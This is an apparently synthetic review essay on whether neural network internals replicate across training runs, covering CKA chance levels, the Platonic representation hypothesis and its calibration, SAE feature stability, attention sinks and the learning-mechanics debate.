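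Shi and colleagues prove that in a linear autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input without nonlinear functions), training in very small steps preserves such differences from the initial weights. In their experiment without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs did in the limit of infinite data. With weight decay, which penalizes one choice of V less than the others, runs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more training examples.

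Real networks only partly followed this theory. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 images without weight decay, and the neighbour sets in the layer they examined agreed within the preset tolerance in all 96 pairs. Shi and colleagues had expected unreliable agreement. As predicted, weight decay removed the extra disagreement in distances. Bali and colleagues also found attention heads more stable with weight decay, though possibly for a different reason.

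### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious claim based on similarity scores. It proposes that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the networks come to represent the world that produced them.

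"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect models' representations to converge as the models grow. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Another is that larger models can express more functions, so two of them are more likely to both reach the best solution.

Their first test used 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. Models that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar neighbour sets than models that did poorly. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions, so the two tables of similarities had matching rows. Neighbour overlap was higher for language models that predicted text better, and also for better vision models.

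If this holds, relations between inputs replicate across architectures, corpora and even modalities. That would not settle whether these relations reflect a model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data align but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated, because the probability distribution of events in the world is not itself a representation, so other representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that scores based on covariance can't establish what a representation is about.

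### Why wide layers look alike

A more basic problem with the evidence for alignment is that some scores rise with a network's size even if the networks have nothing in common. We can calculate this effect for CKA. Let X and Y be n × d matrices with all entries drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

The matrix XᵀY has d² entries. Each is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers, with mean 0 and variance n. The expected numerator is therefore

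‖XᵀY‖² ≈ n d².

The matrix XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about n, whose squares add up to d n². It also has about d² other entries with an expected square of n. Together,

‖XᵀX‖² ≈ d n² + d² n = d n (n + d).

The same holds for YᵀY, so the denominator ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ is also about d n (n + d), and

CKA ≈ n d² / (d n (n + d)) = d / (n + d).

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers have a CKA of about 0.43 at width 768 and 0.80 at width 4,096. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so both layers' tables of similarities between inputs have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and therefore resemble each other. Reducing the chance level to 0.05 at width 4,096 would take about 78,000 inputs.

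Such a score can replicate almost perfectly. If a second laboratory repeated the calculation at width 768 with fresh random numbers, its result would typically differ from the first by about 0.001. This agreement would not be evidence of shared structure, because it comes from the score's bias, which replicates. Wider networks would score higher just as reliably, which could look like convergence.

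Real layers rarely use all their channels equally, so their chance level is usually lower than these values. Shi and colleagues show that if one shuffles the inputs of one network at random, the expected CKA is

√(P_X P_Y) / (n − 1), where P = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

and the λ are the variances along a layer's principal directions. P measures the effective dimension: ten equally important directions give 10, and one dominant direction gives about 1. For two layers with P = 20, chance is only 0.02 with 1,000 inputs. For the Gaussian data above, the formula gives d / (n + d) again.

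Width can also inflate the similarity score when two representations do share a signal. Gröger and colleagues describe two sets of vectors with a true CKA of ρ², where ρ measures the strength of the shared signal. With n fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, so even a true value of 0.25 would eventually be measured as near-perfect agreement.

For n inputs, neighbour overlap has a chance level of k / (n − 1), because a random set of k neighbours contains any given other input with that probability. The chance level doesn't depend on width, and is about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,000.

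### Searching for the best pair of layers

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so researchers often compare all pairs and report the highest score. Comparing more pairs raises the maximum expected by chance. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 (from two 12-layer networks) would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 768 (from networks with 24 and 32 layers) would be about 3.2.

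Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so fewer of the comparisons are independent. But the search can also favour the layers with the highest chance level, and deeper models tend to be wider, so the two sources of bias reinforce each other.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by permutation. They shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one, recompute every layer pair with the same shuffle, and take the maximum again. After at least 200 shuffles, they find the threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

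calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ,

where s is the original score. If a small model has s = 0.50 and τ = 0.44, its calibrated score is 0.11. If a large model has s = 0.82 and τ = 0.81, its calibrated score is 0.05. The raw score rises with size while the calibrated score falls.

Shuffling breaks the link between the two networks' inputs, so it does not remove the similarity that even untrained networks have because they receive the same input. Gröger and colleagues report that calibrated CKA stayed at zero even for two unrelated random networks with identical inputs. That result is unlikely to hold in general. Two wide random linear maps roughly preserve the distances between their inputs, so they should agree well above chance unless the inputs have far more coordinates than the networks have channels. Comparisons between runs of one architecture therefore still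 need untrained networks as a baseline. The problem is smaller when one network receives pictures and the other receives captions.

### The trend after correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models using 1,024 pictures and captions and 204 pairs of models. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability, though the Procrustes row covers only 48 of the model pairs.

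| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a radial basis function kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Most of the trend disappeared for the scores in the first four rows, which depend on distances across the whole set of inputs. The trend in neighbour overlap hardly changed. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that capable networks converge on which inputs are near one another but not on the overall geometry. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, since networks with the same distances between all inputs must also have the same neighbours.

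The remaining correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is not evidence of a trend by itself. The 204 pairs include only 12 different language models, and a correlation of that size among 12 independent points would not be statistically significant. The correction removed most of the evidence that global similarity grows with capability, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of score.

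A test with videos gave the same pattern. Calibrated CKA between video and language models showed no trend with capability. Neighbour overlap rose with the language model's capability when the video model was one of the two largest. With smaller video models, overlap stayed low regardless of the language model.

The evidence is weaker for the further claim that networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how near they are. This claim rests on a version of CKA that gives two inputs at distance D the similarity exp(−D² / 2σ²). With σ = 0.1, calibrated scores fell to about zero. But two inputs at distance 1 then have a similarity of exp(−50), so almost every off-diagonal entry in the similarity matrix is close to zero. Raw scores were near 1 however the inputs were paired, which leaves the test little room to detect agreement.

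### Objections to the correction

Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold for a maximum over layers depends on the layer pair with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair with the best match. Suppose the best-matching pair scores 0.40 and has a chance level of 0.05, while another pair has a chance level of 0.35. Calibrating against 0.35 leaves a score of 0.08, whereas calibrating against the matching pair's own chance level would leave 0.37. The permutation test still shows correctly whether there is any similarity, but its calibrated maximum is a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes.

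They tested this on four language model families. The table gives the average rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA with each of 17 vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Raw | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

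The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, but disappeared or reversed in the other families. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend in either direction. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, halfway through the network or at its end, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in each of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

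The unbiased CKA row in Gröger and colleagues' results also needs explaining. Unbiased CKA is designed to have a chance level of zero, and with 1,024 inputs its standard deviation under shuffling is only 0.0014. Calibration should therefore make only a small correction and rarely change the ranking of models, yet it lowered the correlation from 0.65 to −0.01. In Shi and colleagues' four families, calibration changed the trend of an unbiased CKA by at most 0.06. The two studies define the trend differently, but that alone does not explain why the effects differed so much.

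Preprocessing matters at least as much. Huh and colleagues' procedure clips extreme values and then scales each vector to length 1. With this procedure, CKA and neighbour overlap both rose with model size in BLOOMZ at mid-depth, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84 after subtracting the chance level. Without clipping, both fell with size, and the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. Massive activations are a plausible cause of this reversal. Neighbour overlap is less affected by width, but its trend can still depend on how an analyst treats a few channels.

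### How many neighbours two models share

The preserved trend in neighbour overlap is weak evidence of how much the models agree. With k = 10, Shi and colleagues found a median overlap between vision and language models of 0.091 on 256 images and 0.0085, or fewer than one neighbour in a hundred, on 16,384 images. Relative to chance, however, the overlap was higher on the larger set, at about 14 times the chance level compared with 2.3 times on the smaller one.

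According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse on larger sets and inferred that the shared structure is coarse. Part of the drop comes from the measure, because adding images brings each image's ten nearest neighbours closer, so the score measures agreement at a finer scale. Overlap stayed nearly constant when the number of neighbours (k) grew in proportion to the number of images (n), and at the same ratio of k to n, values for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4%. Overlaps from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same ratio.

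You and colleagues (2026) looked for structure beyond neighbours in the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length. But this tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In Shi and colleagues' data, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared, so tree overlap and neighbour overlap are far from independent measures.

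When the number of inputs rose from 256 to 16,384, neighbour overlap at k = 10 barely changed for four pairs of Pythia-410M runs that differed only in seed. It fell somewhat for pairs of vision models and steeply for pairs of a vision and a language model. A larger set of inputs tests agreement at a finer scale, so the Pythia runs agree on neighbours about as well at fine scales as at coarse ones, while vision and language models agree mainly on coarser groupings.

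## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the nine cases, some summary of the network replicated when researchers changed the seed, the data or the model, but a more detailed description did not.

| Case | What varied | Summary that repeated | What did not repeat | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia training runs | Seed | Accuracy and probe curves | Answers to individual questions | Two of the ten 410M runs went wrong |
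| Neurons and clusters | Seed | A layer's activation profile, quality of clusters | Most neurons, members of clusters | 1% to 6% of neurons recur |
| SAE features | Mostly the SAE's seed | Reconstruction error | Up to 70% of features in language models | About half the features in one GPT-2 layer recur in nearly every run |
| Attention heads | Seed | Time at which a kind of head forms | Which head has the role, and its exact layer | Approximate depth recurs |
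| Circuits | Prompts and analysis settings | Circuit's error | Many of its edges | Some settings changed the conclusion too |
| Massive activations | Seed | Presence and growth curve | Channels | Sink strength varied greatly in small models |
| Intrinsic dimension | Model, corpus, estimator | Peak in the middle layers | Exact layer and height of the peak | By principal components, 14 of 58 models lack the rise |
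| Anisotropy | Model family, training settings | High average cosine in some layer of many transformers | Its value, and the layers that show it | Low average cosine in Pythia's final layer |
| Similarity scores | Model, kind of input | Growth of neighbour overlap with capability | Most of the growth of CKA, after correction for chance | Clipping extreme values can reverse a trend |

The nine rows provide less evidence for the pattern than their number suggests. Only the studies of neurons, attention heads and massive activations retrain the network and look for the same part again. Most SAE studies retrain the SAE but keep the same network, and the circuit studies repeat only the analysis. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) cites several studies in which models of different architecture and size used different circuits for the same task, but those models differ in far more than their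 seed. For intrinsic dimension, anisotropy and similarity scores, researchers compared summary measures and did not track individual parts.

Four things help to explain why summaries repeat: averaging, indifference to labels, the constraints that training imposes, and lenient tests.

### Averages over many parts

Suppose a layer has n neurons, and each neuron's typical activation varies across runs with variance s². Let r be the correlation between any two neurons, which is positive if both tend to be high in the same runs. The variance of the layer's mean is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

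Var(mean) = [n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] / n² = s² (r + (1 − r)/n).

GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer. If they vary independently, the correlation r between them is 0 and their mean has a standard deviation of 0.018s, where s is the standard deviation of a single neuron. The mean therefore repeats about 55 times more precisely than a single neuron does. If r is 0.01, the mean's standard deviation is 0.10s, the same as for 97 independent neurons. Adding more neurons would hardly reduce it, because the mean's variance includes the term s²r, which doesn't depend on the number of neurons n.

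Anything that affects a whole run contributes to r. For example, averaging over many questions didn't correct the accuracy of the two faulty 410M runs, because the fault affected many answers at once. The formula also assumes that the parts vary by similar amounts. If one channel accounts for most of a vector's length, the length is about as unpredictable as that channel.

Peng and colleagues published counts that allow a rough test. They trained SAEs of three sizes on embeddings from a Gemini model, then trained each size again with a new seed. They also counted how many features of each SAE persist, meaning they have a match in every larger SAE.

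| Features in the SAE | Matched in the new run | Persistent, original run | Persistent, new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 48.8% |

In the SAE with 32,768 features, almost half the features lack a counterpart in the new run, yet the share that persists changed by less than half a percentage point. If each feature persisted or failed independently, chance would typically make the two shares differ by about 3 points at the smallest size, 1 at the middle size and 0.4 at the largest. The unrounded differences are 2.0, 0.1 and 0.4 points. Averaging over independent features is therefore enough to explain how closely the share repeats, although features common to both runs also make the two shares more similar.

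Averaging can also stabilise an intervention. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds a steering vector for Gemma-2-2B by averaging the decoder directions of the SAE features in a circuit. A second random draw of example texts produced circuits whose edges had a Jaccard overlap with the originals of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors from the two draws had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, respectively. The paper attributes the vectors' higher similarity to averaging, which makes them insensitive to the exact choice of edges.

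That can't be the whole explanation, because the task with the lower edge overlap has the more similar vectors. A few strong features common to both sycophancy circuits may dominate the average. Or the features may point in such similar directions that almost any selection gives the same vector. Averaging the directions of randomly chosen features would test the second possibility.

### Summaries that ignore labels

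The neurons in a layer are interchangeable before training, so in a layer of 2,048 neurons, the chance that a given role ends up in the same neuron in two runs is only about 1 in 2,048. The same reasoning applies to the heads in a layer and, at least at the start, to the channels of the residual stream.

Layers and training steps have a fixed order, whereas the heads within a layer are interchangeable. Layer 3 always receives what layer 2 has computed, and step 1,000 has the same learning rate in every Pythia run of a given size. A head's approximate depth and the time at which it forms can therefore recur across runs, but its index can recur only by chance.

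A summary that ignores indices, such as an average activation, doesn't depend on how they happen to be assigned. The average cosine, CKA, neighbour overlap and nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension are unaffected by both reordering and rotation.

Reordering the dimensions doesn't change the max-to-median ratio of a massive activation, but rotating them does, so rotation invariance can't explain why large single values appear in every Pythia run. The way Adam scales its steps is a more plausible explanation.

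The order of the features also doesn't explain why so many SAE features lack a partner, since the matching already undoes any reordering. They lack one because the SAEs learned different directions.

### A fixed total with a free division

Training often fixes a total but leaves open how the parts divide it. The smallest example is a network with two weights, a and b, whose output for the input x is abx. Suppose the data call for an output of 10x, and training proceeds in very small gradient steps. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab, then a changes at the rate −gb and b at the rate −ga. It follows that

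d(a² − b²)/dt = 2a(−gb) − 2b(−ga) = 0.

The difference a² − b² keeps its initial value throughout training. A run that starts with a = 2 and b = 1 ends with a ≈ 3.41 and b ≈ 2.93. A run that starts with a = 1 and b = 2 ends with these two values swapped. Both networks compute 10x, so the data determine the product ab but not how it is divided between a and b, which depends on the initial weights.

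Weight decay changes this result by shrinking a² − b² towards zero, so both runs end with nearly equal weights. This is a simple case of what Shi, Han and colleagues found in linear autoencoders.

In larger networks, too, an overall property can stay much the same while the components behind it differ. In the 51-million-parameter model of McClendon and colleagues, training pulled the sink token's vector back towards its usual size by about the same fraction whether the excess was in one channel or in 16. Pythia-160M could still complete a name after the particular heads that had supplied this ability no longer did.

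If the training recipe determines a measured value, changing the recipe should change that value. This holds for attention sinks, which nearly vanish when each head has a gate, and for induction heads, which form at a different training step when the batch size changes. Agreement between seeds that share a recipe is therefore no evidence that the value would be the same under another recipe.

### Lenient and strict tests

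Part of the contrast comes from the tests. Suppose two unrelated curves over 12 layers are each a random mixture of a straight slope and a symmetrical hump, with the two shapes contributing equally on average. About one such pair in seven will have a correlation above 0.9. If the 12 values in each curve were independent of one another, this would happen in about one pair in 30,000. A smooth curve over 12 layers provides far fewer than 12 independent pieces of evidence, so a high correlation between two such curves can easily arise by chance.

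Matching features by cosine similarity is a far stricter test. In 768 dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with any of 32,768 others is below one in 10¹⁰⁰. The threshold excludes accidental matches, but it also counts a feature as missing when its closest counterpart has a cosine of 0.69, even if the two are active on almost the same tokens.

The choice of threshold can change which runs look most alike. Venhoff and colleagues compared their first 15-feature SAE with retrained versions. Fourteen of its features had a match in the third run and 12 in the second, but the average cosine between paired features was higher for the second run (0.850) than for the third (0.834).

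Gerasimov and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and found that raising the threshold always lowered the share of stable features but didn't change the ranking of the SAE designs. Replacing their matching rule with strict one-to-one pairing produced almost the same matches. The ranking of designs by reproducibility is therefore more reliable than the percentage for any one design.

Researchers could compare summaries and parts more fairly by testing whether each matches its counterpart in another run more closely than it matches something that ought to differ. They might compare a curve over layers with the curve of another model family, and a feature with the most similar other feature in the same dictionary.

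### The case for a theory of coarse statistics

If summaries are what repeats, a theory may be best built on them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is emerging and proposes calling it learning mechanics. In the Imbue interview *Learning mechanics*, Jamie Simon describes it as a "fundamental, mechanistic, mathematical science" of how networks learn and behave. The analogy is to branches of physics such as statistical mechanics, which predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

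Researchers know the equations of training and can record every weight, gradient and activation, which is rarely possible in other sciences. But networks have so many interacting parts that Simon and colleagues look for laws about aggregate quantities, and they point to several that already exist.

Under the scaling law, test loss within a family of architectures falls as a power law in computing power, data and network size. Nobody can yet calculate the exponents in advance for realistic networks.

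Another is the "edge of stability". If the loss along some direction is ½cw², where c is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηc)w. When c exceeds 2/η, w oscillates with growing size. With η = 0.01 this threshold is 200, so w shrinks to −0.5w at c = 150 but grows to −1.5w at c = 250. In several image classifiers trained on the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature rose during training until it was close to 2/η and then stayed there. The learning rate thus sets a property of the whole network without determining any individual weight.

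In a third example, neural collapse, a classifier's final-layer vectors gather around one average per class. The averages end up equally far apart, so with three classes they form an equilateral triangle. The triangle can point in any direction without losing its shape.

Simon and colleagues also study networks in the limit of infinitely many neurons per layer, where theorists can describe the neurons as a population and ignore what each one does. In layers of random, untrained neurons, the similarity between two inputs is an average over neurons, so by the law of large numbers any two wide layers give nearly the same value. This is another reason to compare trained networks with untrained ones.

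Under the population picture, the neurons of two wide networks come from the same population, so each neuron should have a closer counterpart in the other network as the layers widen. The results so far don't support this. Widening image classifiers barely improved their neuron matches, and the larger GPT-2 had a smaller share of universal neurons than the small one. Neither result refutes the picture, because if the population is spread over many dimensions, close counterparts may become common only in enormous layers.

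As a caution about its own method, the paper notes that most aggregate quantities follow no simple, general law, or don't appear to until someone plots them against the right variable. A researcher who tries many statistics and reports the smoothest will find apparent laws too easily. Testing those laws on new seeds and new model families is a safeguard against this.

### Physics, biology and interpretability

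Simon and colleagues present learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology. The study of a model's abilities, personality and goals would then be its psychology. They expect learning mechanics and interpretability to help each other. A theory of training could define terms such as "feature" precisely and explain when it is reasonable to assume that features are directions or that circuits involve only a few components. Interpretability researchers find phenomena for the theory to explain, such as induction heads.

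They also cite the similarity of representations across seeds, architectures and kinds of data as evidence of universal behaviour, and say that this similarity can extend to single neurons. One of the studies they cite for this is the 2015 comparison of ImageNet classifiers by Li and colleagues, in which most units in the deeper layers had no matching unit in another network. They acknowledge that convergence between models depends heavily on the similarity measure, and list what exactly converges as an open problem in the field.

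*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay by someone whose own research falls under that new label, gives a reason to expect universality. Magnets and liquids behave alike near their critical points, although their particles have little in common, because most microscopic details stop mattering at larger scales. Physicists can calculate which details drop out in these systems, but there is no comparable general calculation for trained networks, so researchers have to find out by varying the seed, the data and the architecture one at a time.

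### Objections to learning mechanics

*Quick paper review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that learning mechanics will be a useful or broad theory. It accepts that some theory will probably emerge, but argues that the work so far has mostly explained known phenomena after the fact. According to the post, the main practical success is a set of rules for carrying learning rates over from narrow networks to wide ones, which engineers could have found by experiment or with a toy model. The post also argues that learning mechanics offers no prospect of recovering the algorithm a particular network has learned, and so can't be used to audit that network rigorously.

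A commenter on the review compares the theory's successes to the fact that each firing neuron in a brain must, on average, cause about one other to fire. If it caused 1.1, activity would grow more than a hundredfold in 50 steps, and if it caused 0.9, activity would fall to half a percent of its starting level. This holds for any working brain, whatever it is thinking about. The commenter thinks most results of deep learning theory are similarly coarse and describe signals more than structured computation, and expects more from a theory of data.

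Simon and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They reply that a theory of one component can be useful before anyone has a theory of whole language models, and that the field needs theories of both data and learning. They don't claim that their approach will reveal what a given circuit does, so they want interpretability work alongside it. In a later comment under another critical LessWrong post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a sceptic reports being slightly more optimistic after reading work on infinitely wide networks.

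The objection about algorithms matters most for replication. A law that holds for every seed can't by itself explain differences between seeds.

### Parts that recur and summaries that vary

Some parts recur reliably, such as a strong previous-token head in every Pythia run that Trott examined and most features in Peng and colleagues' smallest SAE.

The SAEs retrained by Venhoff and colleagues reverse the usual contrast, because their features varied less between runs than a simple summary of the run, the number of training epochs. Training stopped after 17 to 35 epochs, a twofold difference, but on average 14 of the 15 features matched. The final losses were almost equal, between 0.693 and 0.695.

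Researchers can also make an unstable analysis more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats a circuit search 1,000 times, each time after randomly deleting some of the data. Across 40 runs of this whole procedure for each of 100 ImageNet classes, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.973, and no pair fell below 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. Much of this stability comes from averaging over many searches. If a component appears in half of all searches, its measured share over 1,000 searches has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, so only components close to the cut-off can move in or out of the circuit. But all 40 runs used the same network, so the high overlap doesn't show that a retrained network would have the same circuit.

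Finer comparisons sometimes hold up better than coarser ones. After correction for chance, agreement between vision and language models on which inputs are close neighbours still grew with capability, but most of the growth in global similarity disappeared. Neighbour overlap is still a summary, but it preserves local detail that a global score can miss.

Some coarse statistics vary widely between seeds. Rizwan and colleagues describe whether attention sinks form in their small language models as close to a coin toss. The average attention to the first token, which can range from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation between 0.10 and 0.20 across three seeds in each of four architectures. Each average covers many tokens and heads, but they all belong to one network in which a sink has either formed or not, so r in the formula for the mean is large.

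In the Pythia runs, scores on gender bias benchmarks varied more between seeds than accuracy did. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models' actual biases differ less than the scores do and that the benchmarks are unreliable, partly because some have few test items, but they didn't test this. Splitting a benchmark in half and scoring the same model on both halves would show how much of the spread comes from the test items.

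These exceptions suggest that the size of what is measured does not fully predict whether it will recur. Properties determined by the data and training recipe tend to recur, including some single features that respond to common patterns. Even a measurement of the whole network can vary if it depends on chance early in training.

### What a coarse summary leaves out

Summaries become more stable by discarding information, which also makes more networks indistinguishable. Recording a layer's 768 channels on 1,000 inputs gives 768,000 numbers. A table of the dot products between the recorded vectors, which ignores rotation, has 500,500 distinct entries. The vectors have 768 singular values, and the entropy of those values is a single number.

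The same value of a summary statistic can therefore arise in very different ways. An average cosine of 0.77 can come from one constant channel or from a small offset in every channel. Training loss also can't distinguish learning from memorisation. *Quick paper review* mentions, in its replies to comments, a well-known 2016 result that networks trained by ordinary gradient methods can fit randomly assigned labels. Such a network may reach the same low training loss as one trained on the true labels, although it has learned nothing that would help with new images.

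This limits what a researcher can do with a replicated summary. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a particular model needs to know which parts of that model produce it. Disabling one head in Pythia-1B sharply reduced the model's accuracy on questions about another person's beliefs. That result holds for Pythia-1B as trained, whether or not a new training run would develop a similar head.

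### Checks for a real regularity

Each of the following checks would have exposed a problem in at least one of the cases, or did so.

| Check | Case that needed it |
|---|---|
| Measure untrained networks | Neurons matched better between untrained image classifiers than between trained ones |
| Shuffle the pairing of inputs | The correlation between CKA and capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 |
| Leave out the first token or the largest channels | One huge vector can make a whole layer look compressed |
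| Plot the parts of a ratio separately | The max-to-median ratio rose while the largest activation fell |
| Change the estimator | Gemma-3-4B's dimension profile changed with the criterion for accurate reconstruction |
| Control the sample | The mix of final words may have produced the late peak in intrinsic dimension |
| Plot every run | Models trained on addition split into successes and failures |
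| Test another model family | Pythia contradicted the claim that all transformers have anisotropic final layers |
| Verify what the runs have in common | Three Pythia runs did not vary the factor in their label |

A control also has to resemble what it is compared with. When McClendon and colleagues disturbed a massive activation, training restored it more strongly than it restored a random channel, which suggested a mechanism specific to massive activations. But the random channel had far smaller activations, and the difference disappeared when they compared disturbances that changed the size of the whole vector equally. Nandan and colleagues' ablation of universal neurons needs a matched control for the same reason.

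For SAEs, Barez and colleagues recommend reporting feature stability across seeds along with the reconstruction loss. The two measures can give opposite impressions, as they did for the drug-design network.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Rizwan and colleagues count a difference between two architectures only if it exceeds both the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions and the spread between seeds. Their standard model answered 32% of questions correctly and a hybrid design 6%, with spreads of 3.9 and 2.7 points, so three seeds are enough to tell them apart. Adding a gate to the standard model lowered average attention to the first token by 0.055, but the spreads were nearly 0.2. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level would require about 180 runs of each version.
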